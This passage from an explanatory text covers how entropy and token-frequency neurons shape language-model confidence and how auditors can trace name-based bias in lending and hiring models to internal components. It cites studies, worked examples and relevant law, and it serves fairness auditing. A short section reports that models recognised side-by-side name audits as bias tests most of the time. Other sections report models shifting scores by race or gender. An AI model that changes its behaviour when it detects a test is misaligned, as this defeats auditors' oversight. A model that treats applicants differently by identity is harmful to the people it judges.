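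They also checked whether such neurons change what the model outputs. In Llama 2 7B, they fixed each last-layer neuron at its average over 4,000 tokens and plotted the change in entropy against the percentage of tokens for which the model's top prediction changed. The neurons that acted through the normalisation changed the entropy a lot but rarely changed the top prediction. These neurons are not pure scale components, though, because part of their output still reaches the logits directly.

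The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The training method may explain some of the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two copies of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, a technique that switches off random activations during training. The copy trained with dropout had an unembedding with weaker directions, especially the ten or so weakest. They suggest that this encourages entropy neurons to form, but did not test it.

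One neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, seems to lower the model's confidence as a hedge against mistakes. Preventing it from rising above its average slightly reduced the loss where the model was right and sharply increased it where the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, and the neuron's activity limited the resulting loss.

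The neuron is especially active when a text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens twice in a row, so that it could predict the second copy from the first. Holding the neuron's activation down during the second copy cut the entropy by up to 70%. In ordinary web text with repeated six-token phrases, the cut was at most 20%.

An attention head in an earlier layer detects repetition and drives much of this activity. Disabling the head cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over many repeated passages, which removes information about what was repeated, cut the activation only to about 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to the fact that something was repeated. A loan file that lists the same payments twice might change a model's confidence in this way without adding evidence, and an early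 attention head could be part of the cause.

### Evidence from later studies

Baroni and colleagues replaced the normalisation scale in GPT-2 with a constant and used the modified model to check how entropy neurons work. They fixed each of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at its average activation over 1,000 sequences. This raised the loss in the original model for all three neurons but did not change it in the modified one, which confirms that the neurons need the normalisation to work, at least in GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues doubted that the missing effect of these neurons could explain all of the modified model's extra confidence, so other parts of the model probably regulate confidence too.

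Entropy neurons do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from the base models they are built from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected the 25% of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors, then kept the ten with the lowest LogitVar, in both the base and chat models. The two sets of neurons overlapped heavily and had very similar statistics. But these statistics describe only the weights, so a chat model could still activate the same neurons more strongly or more weakly than its base model does.

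*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) suggests that entropy neurons can affect which answer a model chooses. It used prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, so the answer showed which of the two the model relied on. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average changed the source of the answer more than doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons. Rescaling the logits can't change a model's top token, so if the model always outputs that token, the selected neurons must also have favoured some tokens over others. A similar switch in a lending model could change how much a decision depends on the applicant's file rather than on associations from the training text.

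### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found another type of neuron that regulates confidence, the token frequency neuron. When a model has little information about the next token, it can reasonably predict each token about as often as it appears in ordinary text. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, the output distribution was closer to these frequencies when its entropy was high. Token frequency neurons move the output toward or away from these frequencies by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

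To identify token frequency neurons, the researchers again fixed one neuron at a time at its average. They then restored the part of the logits that lies along the frequency direction, so that only the neuron's other effects remained. For five selected neurons in Pythia 410M, this removed much of the effect on the loss. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, about 60% of the effect of the strongest token frequency neurons came through the frequency direction.

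Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies, but it does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron corrects for this.

Unlike a scale component, such a neuron can favour one of two answers. If it adds $c$ times the log-frequency of each token and $p_t$ is the frequency of token $t$, the margin changes by:

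$$\Delta m = c\,\log\frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{distractor}}}$$

The change is zero only when the two answer words are equally common. Suppose that "approve" is three times as common as "deny" in the training text and that $c$ is −0.2 (both numbers are invented). The margin then falls by 0.22, from 1.5 to 1.28. This shift does not depend on the applicant's credit, and it would turn an approval into a denial if the margin were below 0.22.

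Contrast doesn't remove this effect, since the neuron does favour "deny". An auditor can reduce it by choosing answer words of similar frequency, or by asking for A or B and swapping what the letters mean. Any preference for one letter, including a preference for the more common one, then averages out across the two versions.

### When the size of the margin matters

A scale component's effect on applicants depends on how the lender uses the model's output. If the lender takes the top answer, only the sign of the margin matters, so the applicant in the example gets the loan with or without the scale component.

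Many lenders would use a score instead. A natural one is the probability of "approve" divided by the total probability of "approve" and "deny". The scale component lowers this score from 0.82 to 0.77. A lender who approves only above 0.80 would now refuse the applicant, even though "approve" is still the model's top answer and no component has moved in favour of denial.

A cutoff of 0.80 corresponds to a margin of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With the scale component active, an applicant needs a margin of at least 1.73 before scaling to reach the cutoff, so applicants with margins between 1.39 and 1.73 lose the loan. Below 0.5, the component raises the split instead of lowering it. If the lender sends applicants above 0.20 to a human reviewer and rejects the rest, an applicant with a margin of −1.5 has a split of 0.18 without the component and is rejected. The component raises the split to 0.23,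 so the application goes to a reviewer.

If the component were equally active for everyone, the lender could correct for it by lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.75. But entropy neurons respond to the text, so the divisor can differ between applicants. Suppose the lender has money for one loan and ranks applicants by their splits. The scale component is active for one applicant and shrinks their margin from 1.5 to 1.2. It is inactive for another, whose margin stays at 1.3. The second applicant now ranks higher, though the first had the larger margin before scaling. If a name or an address made the component more active, the component could change who gets a loan without changing the top answer for any applicant.

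### A test for sorting components

An auditor can work out what a component does from the combination of changes it causes:

1. Replace the component's output with its average over many loan prompts, and let all later layers respond.
2. Compute the final logits twice, once with the final scale $s$ held at its original value (frozen) and once with $s$ recomputed (free).
3. From each set of logits, record the margins over several distractors, the probability of the answer, the entropy and the top answer.
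4. Repeat this for many applicants, including some whom the model rejects.

The next table shows the test results for the five loan components, starting from the model with the scale component active. To simplify the arithmetic, we delete each component rather than averaging it and assume that only the scale component changes the length of the stream.

| Component removed | Margin over "deny" | Margin over "refer" | P(approve) | Entropy | Top answer |
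|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.74 | 0.69 | approve |
| Format | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 1.30 | approve |
| Credit | −0.4 | 3.0 | 0.39 | 0.84 | deny |
| Name | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.81 | 0.59 | approve |
| Offset | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.74 | 0.69 | approve |
| Scale, with $s$ frozen | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.74 | 0.69 | approve |
| Scale, with $s$ free | 1.5 | 4.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | approve |

Removing the name component has almost the same effect on most measures as removing the scale component. Either removal raises the probability of "approve" to 0.81, lowers the entropy and does not change the top answer. But the name component responds to the applicant's name, while the scale component favours no answer.

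Freezing the scale distinguishes the scale component from the name component, because only the scale component's effect disappears. Comparing the two margins also distinguishes them. Removing the scale component multiplies both margins by 1.25, while removing the name component raises the margin over "deny" by a third but the margin over "refer" by only about 5%. A component that changes every margin by the same factor is a scale component, while one that changes them unevenly favors some answers over others.

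Entropy alone is a poor way to tell whether a component affects the choice, because removing the credit component, which determines the choice, changes the entropy by about as much as removing the scale component.

Real components will often change the margin both directly and through the scale. If replacing a component changes the margin by 0.5 with the scale free and by 0.3 with it frozen, then 0.2 of the change came through the scale. Stolfo and colleagues report these shares for the loss, not for the margin between two answers, so an auditor can't reuse them directly.

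A token frequency neuron would look like a component that favours one answer, because its effect remains after freezing and differs between distractors. To identify it, the auditor can add distractors of very different frequencies and check whether the change in each margin follows the logarithm of the frequency ratio. The auditor can also replace "approve" and "deny" with other words for the same decisions, since a component that responds to credit should still favour the same decision.

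Letting later layers respond in step 1 matters for components before the last layer, such as the head in GPT-2 Small that activates an entropy neuron several layers later.

### Components behind stated confidence

A model's stated confidence, such as "I am 90% confident", is a separate output, so none of this explains it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the components that make stated confidence too high in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They had two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer questions from three factual sets and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99.

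A rating has many possible values, so there is no single target and distractor. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a margin between two groups of tokens, subtracting the average logit of six low ratings (from 0 to 30) from the average logit of six high ones (from 70 to 99). Where a model was wrong, they built a second prompt by changing only its answer to the correct one. The change in the margin correlated well with the change in the rating (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama).

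The search for components covered only cases where the model was confidently wrong and the replacement sharply lowered its confidence. Integrated gradients scored every connection between components by its share of the change. In Qwen, the top components were mostly MLP layers in the last third of the model. In Llama, they included several MLP layers and two attention heads in the middle layers. Keeping 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, preserved at least about 70% of the effect, and the share levelled off above 85% as more were kept. Removing the same 3,000 connections eliminated 74–79% of the margin.

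To test whether the components respond to truth, Zhao and colleagues replaced the wrong answers in Qwen with other text. The table gives the average change in the margin and how many of the top ten components the search found again.

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Change in margin | Same components in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another name for the correct answer | −8.24 | 9 |
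| A plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | −8.68 | 7 |

For example, when the model had called someone an architect, it became less confident regardless of whether the new answer was "politician" (correct), "priest" or "board game". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components respond to the answer the model committed to and are largely insensitive to whether it is right. This may hold only for the selected cases, because in another group, where the correct answer raised the model's confidence, the search found ten entirely different components.

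They also searched for the components behind the answers, using the answer's logit as the output quantity. For Qwen, only three of the top ten components for the answer were also in the top ten for stated confidence. An auditor who explains a lending model's stated confidence is therefore likely to find components that had little to do with the decision.

The margin between high and low ratings has the same weakness as the margin between two answers, because a component that only rescales the logits changes it too. The last MLP layers of Qwen and Llama were among the top components. Entropy neurons are in these layers, so some of the layers' effect may come from a change of scale at the position where the model writes its rating. Rerunning the patches with the final scale frozen would show how much.

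Weakening the top ten components while the model wrote its confidence rating improved calibration without changing the answer, which the model had already given. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, it fell from 0.28 to 0.19 for Qwen and from 0.17 to 0.07 for Llama. A small gap doesn't prove that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that always stated its average accuracy would have no gap. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to the ratings afterward, gave a smaller gap than weakening the components in all four comparisons, but it needs a set of questions with known answers.

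*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examined larger models and reached a different kind of conclusion about where a model's stated confidence comes from. In Gemma 3 27B, the effects were strongest in layers 20 to 35 of 62. Zhao and colleagues describe the paper's explanation as cached retrieval, meaning the model stores an assessment of its answer and looks it up when asked.

### What the size of a margin represents

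A lender who sets a cutoff assumes that a larger margin means a more reliable decision. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption by asking whether the margin behaves like the signal in a theory from neuroscience. In that theory, an observer receives a noisy signal that favours one of two answers. The signal's sign determines the choice, and its size determines the probability that the choice is right.

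The theory makes two predictions that a score measuring only preference could easily fail to meet. First, among questions of equal difficulty, answers with larger margins should be right more often. Second, as questions get easier, margins should grow for right answers but shrink for wrong ones, because a mistake on an easy question requires noise to overturn strong evidence, which it usually does only narrowly.

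Kumaran and colleagues gave four models that can read images, including Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemini Flash 3, simple visual questions such as which of two noisy patches had the higher contrast. The same image always produces the same logits, so they made many images of equal difficulty that differed in irrelevant details. In Qwen, the size of the margin was a better predictor than difficulty of whether an answer was right (0.907 against 0.864, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). As the contrast difference grew, the size of the margin rose for right answers (slope 8.08) and fell for wrong ones (slope −1.11). The same pattern appeared in every other combination of model and simple visual task they analysed except one, in which the size of the margin stayed flat for wrong answers.

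The pattern also held for questions that Qwen had to answer from memory. It compared the populations of 50,000 pairs of large cities and was right only 61.8% of the time, but among pairs with similar population ratios, its answers were still more likely to be right when the margin was larger.

These tests can't detect a constant change of scale, because multiplying all margins by 1.25 preserves their order. The researchers had to divide the margins by a temperature fitted to other trials of the same task to turn them into accurate probabilities. Without this step, a split of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance of being right. The fitted temperature also corrects for any scale component that is equally active on every input, but not for one whose activity varies.

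In another experiment, Qwen was told to withdraw its answer to a contrast question unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withdrew 87.7% of its answers, although 91.2% of those were correct. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all answers. Its withdrawals overlapped by 91.6% with those of a simple rule that drops the answers with the smallest margins. The model therefore ranked its answers well but applied a far stricter standard than 60%. Likewise, a lender who tells a model to decide only when it is 80% sure could get a sensible ranking but an unpredictable cutoff.

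The theory did less well on harder questions. Kumaran and colleagues blurred pictures of simple objects and asked whether two groups had the same number of objects, or whether a given object was present. The margin still helped predict which answers were right, but the margins of wrong answers no longer shrank as the pictures got clearer. The researchers leave open whether the theory fails here or blur is the wrong measure of evidence. Loan decisions are more like these questions, since nobody can vary the evidence for creditworthiness as precisely as the contrast of a patch.

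Even where all the predictions held, the experiments could not show whether the margin reflects how reliable the evidence is. Two applicants might both have a margin of 1.5, one with twenty years of repayment records and the other with six months. If the margin reflects only how favourable the records look, the second decision is more likely to be wrong, but a single cutoff would treat both as equally safe.

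## Hiring and credit audits that vary only the applicant's identity

An auditor who cannot see inside a model can still test whether an applicant's race or gender affects its decisions. The auditor sends the model two applications that differ only in a cue to identity, such as the name, and compares the answers. This method comes from research on human employers.

### The résumé experiment

In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They typically sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, one had a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White one, such as Emily Walsh. The researchers took the names from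 Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in Chicago did not link to the expected race.

Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names had to send about 15. A White name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé brought applicants with White names nearly 30% more callbacks but helped those with African-American names less, so the gap was wider among better-qualified applicants.

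Because the names were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute the gap in callbacks to them. Earlier studies had sent trained actors to interviews, but two actors always differ in more than race, and the actors knew what the study was for. A name may also signal social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks with the education of mothers who chose each name and found little relationship.

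An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so the four résumés had to differ, and the names had to be assigned at random so that the differences would average out. A language model can judge the same application under both names because it processes each request separately. If the model's provider returns log-probabilities, the auditor can also see how close each decision was.

### Four measures of a gap

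Suppose a loan model judges each of five applications twice, once under a White-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding name, and the lender approves an application whenever the margin of "approve" over "deny" is positive. The margins are invented.

| Application | Margin, White-sounding name | Margin, Black-sounding name | Difference | Decision under both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 | approve |
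| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | approve |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 | deny |
| 5 | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | deny |

The selection-rate gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. Both rates are 60% here, so the gap is 0. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, which is 1 here. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as initial evidence of harm to a group, and the employer then has to show that the selection method is related to the job (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*).

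The margin gap is the average difference between the margins of the same application under the two names. It is 0.5 here, and every application has a lower margin under the Black-sounding name, although no decision changes. If the lender approved only applicants for whom "approve" had at least 60% of the probability shared by the two answers, the cutoff would be a margin of about 0.41. Application 3 would then pass only under the White-sounding name, and the selection-rate ratio would fall to 0.67.

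A scale component that responds to names could also produce a margin gap, but it would move the margins of approved and rejected applicants in opposite directions. In the table, the Black-sounding name lowers both margins. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor should include applicants the model rejects and look at their gaps separately.

The fourth measure uses only discordant pairs, in which the two copies get different decisions. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the first group's copy succeeds and $c$ the number in which only the second group's does. Pairs with matching decisions cancel, so with $n$ pairs the selection-rate gap is $(b-c)/n$. McNemar's test asks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would allow:

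$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If names make no difference on balance, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With the 60% cutoff, the loan example has one discordant pair, so $b = 1$, $c = 0$ and the statistic is 0. The ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule, but a single pair is not evidence of a pattern.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models four pairs of invented candidates for each of about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. The next table shows four of the results, with ratios calculated from the reported callback rates and gaps.

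| Model | Groups compared | Only first group called back | Only second group called back | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, Black | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 0.98 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White, Black | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 0.93 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | White, Black | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 7.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | men, women | 1,137 | 3,926 | −5.80 | 0.79 | 10.5% |

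Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, favoured White names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of those nine gaps are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Most of the gaps are small compared with the 3.2-point gap Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, and every race ratio is above 0.9.

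A gap in percentage points and a ratio can give different impressions of how serious a difference is. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 points, but the callback rate for African-American names was only 6.5%, so the ratio was about 0.67. GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of all candidates, so its gap of 2.12 points leaves the ratio close to 1. The difference looks larger in rejections, because the model rejected Black names about a quarter more often than White ones. The only result in the language-model study that fails the four-fifths rule is Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, which fails narrowly.

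GPT-5.4-mini would pass any test based on group averages, but its decision differed between the two names in 1,775 pairs, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The differences went in both directions about equally often, so they cancelled out in the average while still affecting individual candidates. Some may have nothing to do with names, because models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero. Sending the same application twice under the same name would show how often this happens.

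Gao and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining first pushed models from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and then toward neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and they used one prompt for entry-level jobs.

Comparing two names also can't show whether the model treated one applicant worse than usual or the other better. *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2025 résumé audit that included a copy with no name, reports that some models scored named résumés below that copy and others scored them above it. Gemini-fast, for example, gave an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job lower scores with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with none. If those penalties were equal, an audit that compared only the named résumés would find no gap.

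### Rating one applicant or ranking four

Researchers have found models that favour minority applicants and models that penalise them, sometimes in studies with similar designs. One proposed explanation is the format of the question. In a 2026 study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time and penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side.

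Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two open (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three closed (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). Each field had 12 base applications, and each appeared under 40 names, five for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants with ties allowed.

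The reversal did not appear. The researchers had planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants), and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. The table gives the hiring results for Black names compared with White names. Positive numbers favour Black names.

| Format | Average difference | 95% interval |
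|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking of four | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The rating result may reflect a real but tiny preference. It is in the same direction as the aid study's result and about half the size, and its interval just excludes zero. A similar preference of 0.045 points appeared in lending. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, their combined hiring preference fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

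A null result is informative only if the audit could have found a gap. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19, but could not distinguish 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. The hiring result is stronger because they added 12,000 ranked places after seeing the first estimate, enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the aid study's 0.067 positions. A penalty of that size could have gone unnoticed in lending and triage.

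The order of the applicants had a larger estimated effect than their names. The first applicant listed gained 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so it's unclear which is larger. An auditor who always lists the White-sounding name first could report a racial gap that comes only from the order. Rotating the order prevents this, much as swapping the labels A and B removes a preference for a letter.

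Another problem with side-by-side audits is that the models tied the four applicants every time when they were identical except for names of different races. The models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't by themselves show that the models were hiding a racial preference. The instructions allowed ties, which are reasonable for identical applications but leave no difference to measure. The ranking results above therefore come from applicants of varying quality, with names assigned so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position.

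### Models that recognise a test

Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models, in a separate conversation, what a request had been for. The models described side-by-side copies with different names as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and did so equally often when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. They described the disguised rankings this way 2% of the time, and single applications 0% of the time.

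When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes instead, the models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for 70% of the disguised rankings. But they also picked it for 74% of rankings that contained no racial contrast, so the list probably suggested the answer. The true recognition rate lies between the two measures. Neither measure shows whether recognition changed a decision. In the obvious tests, identical applications and recognition always occurred together, so the researchers could not separate their effects.

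Matching names with applications unevenly can distort an audit, as the schedule did in one of the researchers' own checks. Rewording the instructions seemed to create a gap of 0.32 points against Black names. But the applications that carried Black names in that check averaged 2.96 under the original wording, while those with White names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications under both sets of names, the effect of rewording fell to about 0.01.

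Names are a weak signal of race because the models may not have linked every name with the intended race. The results are also based on just 12 synthetic applications per field. A surname combined with an address can also signal race to a model, and adding details about the employer can bring back a bias that does not appear with a bare prompt.

### Changing the job advertisement

The wording of the job can matter too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared how strongly six open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, would recommend a job to a candidate on a scale from 1 to 10. Each candidate's short profile explicitly stated their gender or race.

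For gender, the researchers wrote 40 advertisements, half with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women scored 6.72 on average with the competitive wording and 7.53 with the cooperative wording. Men scored 6.85 and 7.11, but this difference was not significant. Women trailed men by 0.13 points with the competitive wording and led by 0.42 with the cooperative wording. The job description accounted for most of the change. When the models saw only the description, women's scores still differed by 0.69 points between the two wordings, but when they saw only the job title, there was no significant effect.

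For race, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of advertisements with the same title. One version promised equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

| Candidate | Equal-opportunity wording | Cultural-fit wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

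White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings, so in the combined results the cultural-fit language mostly removed non-White candidates' lead. Mistral 7B was an exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones when the advertisement used that language. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the cultural-fit wording as a penalty for non-White candidates because their scores fell further.

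The models also played job seekers and rated their interest in each job. Under the cultural-fit wording, interest fell by 0.73 points when no race was given, 0.68 for White personas and 1.60 for Black personas, so the stated race accounted for most of the difference between groups. The researchers acknowledge that short profiles with explicit labels probably exaggerate such effects compared with full résumés. Larger models may also behave differently.

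An auditor who tests a model with one job advertisement therefore learns only about that advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend repeating the test for every posting before publication by checking its vocabulary, running it with varied candidate identities, converting the scores into selection rates, and flagging any ratio of those rates below four-fifths.

### What the law asks for

US employment law recognises two theories of discrimination, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. In disparate impact, a neutral practice harms one group more than another, which can be unlawful without proof of intent. A paired audit bears more directly on disparate treatment, since only the identity cue differs. The four-fifths rule was developed for methods of selecting real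 applicants, who differ in many ways, so it applies mainly to disparate impact.

Federal policy has turned against the second theory. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of federal employment law are unconstitutional as regulators currently interpret them. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026.

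The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still lose a disparate-impact case. Private cases also continue. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes hiring software, must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

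In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB also takes the position, on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page, that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, and two groups of plaintiffs have sued. Written arguments in the first case run until January 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Even if a court strikes down the rule, a safe harbour in the Act may protect lenders who followed the rule in good faith, according to the National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor*.

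Lenders still have to notify applicants they refuse, and the Act entitles those applicants to the specific reasons, either in the notice or on request.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Under the city's 2023 rules, these audits calculate selection rates, and the ratios between them, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment and creditworthiness assessment as high-risk uses. Kitahara and Yamaguchi list the resulting duties for providers as documented risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

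None of these rules requires an auditor to measure what happens inside the model. The duty to give reasons for refusing credit comes closest, because a lender that uses a language model has to find out why it output "deny". The lender could ask the model for its reason, but the written answer is a separate output, like stated confidence, and may not match what changed the margin.

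## Tracing a gap between applicants to model components

Suppose a lending model judges one application twice, under the names Emily and Lakisha. The margin of "approve" over "deny" is 2.1 for Emily and 2.0 for Lakisha. A paired audit measures this gap of 0.1 but doesn't locate its source. To find the model components that produced it, an auditor can combine the contrast between "approve" and "deny" in the output with the contrast between Emily and Lakisha in the input.

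### Each component's share of the gap

The auditor runs the model once under each name and uses direct logit attribution to compute every component's contribution to the margin in both runs. If $a_c^{E}$ and $a_c^{L}$ are the contributions of component $c$ for Emily and Lakisha, its share of the gap is:

$$g_c = a_c^{E} - a_c^{L}$$

In each run the contributions add up to the margin, so the shares add up to the gap. Here is an invented example in which the scale $s$ is 1 in both runs.

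| Component | Emily | Lakisha | Average | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Name | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.15 | +0.7 |
| Later component | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.05 | 0.1 |

The credit component decides the application because it supplies nearly the whole margin under both names, but its share of the gap is 0 because it contributes equally to each. The name component creates a gap. Its average contribution is small, but its share is seven times the final gap. The later component, in a deeper layer, offsets most of that share. The format component only raises the model's confidence, so it has a zero in every column.

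Real components may combine these roles. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had language models choose between pairs of invented résumés and estimated how much each qualification raised a candidate's log-odds of selection. In 20 instruction-tuned models, one standard deviation of general skills added 0.19 to the log-odds for a White man without a disability and 0.32 for an otherwise identical woman. In such a model, a component that responds to skills could both decide the application and create a gap. If the credit component in the example contributed 2.0 for Emily and 1.6 for Lakisha, its share of the gap would be 0.4, and an auditor who searched only for components that respond to names would miss it.

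Subtracting one applicant's margin from the other's also removes some effects that remain when the auditor subtracts one answer's score from the other's. If the model favours the letter A regardless of the application, that preference adds the same amount to both margins and cancels in the gap, but it still moves both applicants toward or away from the cutoff.

The gap depends on the distractor, as the margin does. Suppose the format component adds 4 to "approve" and "deny" for Emily but only 3 for Lakisha. It then contributes 0 to the gap between "approve" and "deny" but 1 to the gap between "approve" and "refer". In the loan example with four tokens, that change raises the probability of "refer" from 0.7% to 1.9%. An auditor who compares only approvals with denials would not notice that the model sends Lakisha's file to a human more often.

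### How the normalisation changes the shares

In a real model, each run has its own scale, $s_E$ or $s_L$. If the auditor divides each contribution by the scale of its own run, the shares still add up exactly to the gap. But a component with the same output in both runs then gets a nonzero share whenever the scales differ.

Suppose the name Lakisha causes some component to lengthen the stream by 5%, so $s_E$ is 1 and $s_L$ is 1.05. The credit component now contributes 2.0 for Emily and 1.90 for Lakisha, so its share is 0.10 even though its output is the same for both names. Lakisha's margin falls to 1.90, and the gap nearly doubles to 0.195.

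The auditor can separate the two causes. With $b_c = h_c \cdot u$ for a component's contribution before the division, each share splits exactly into two terms:

$$g_c = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s_E}+\frac{1}{s_L}\right)\left(b_c^{E}-b_c^{L}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(b_c^{E}+b_c^{L}\right)\left(\frac{1}{s_E}-\frac{1}{s_L}\right)$$

The left term comes from the difference in the component's output. The right term comes from the difference in scale, and its sum over all components is a single number for the whole model. In the example, the name component contributes 0.68, the later component −0.59 and the credit component 0. The difference in scale contributes 0.10, about half of the gap of 0.195.

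The scale's part of the gap is proportional to the average of the two applicants' margins before the division, so it is close to zero for borderline applicants. To identify the component that increased the residual stream's norm, the auditor still needs to run the test twice, once with the scale frozen and once with it free.

### Large shares that cancel

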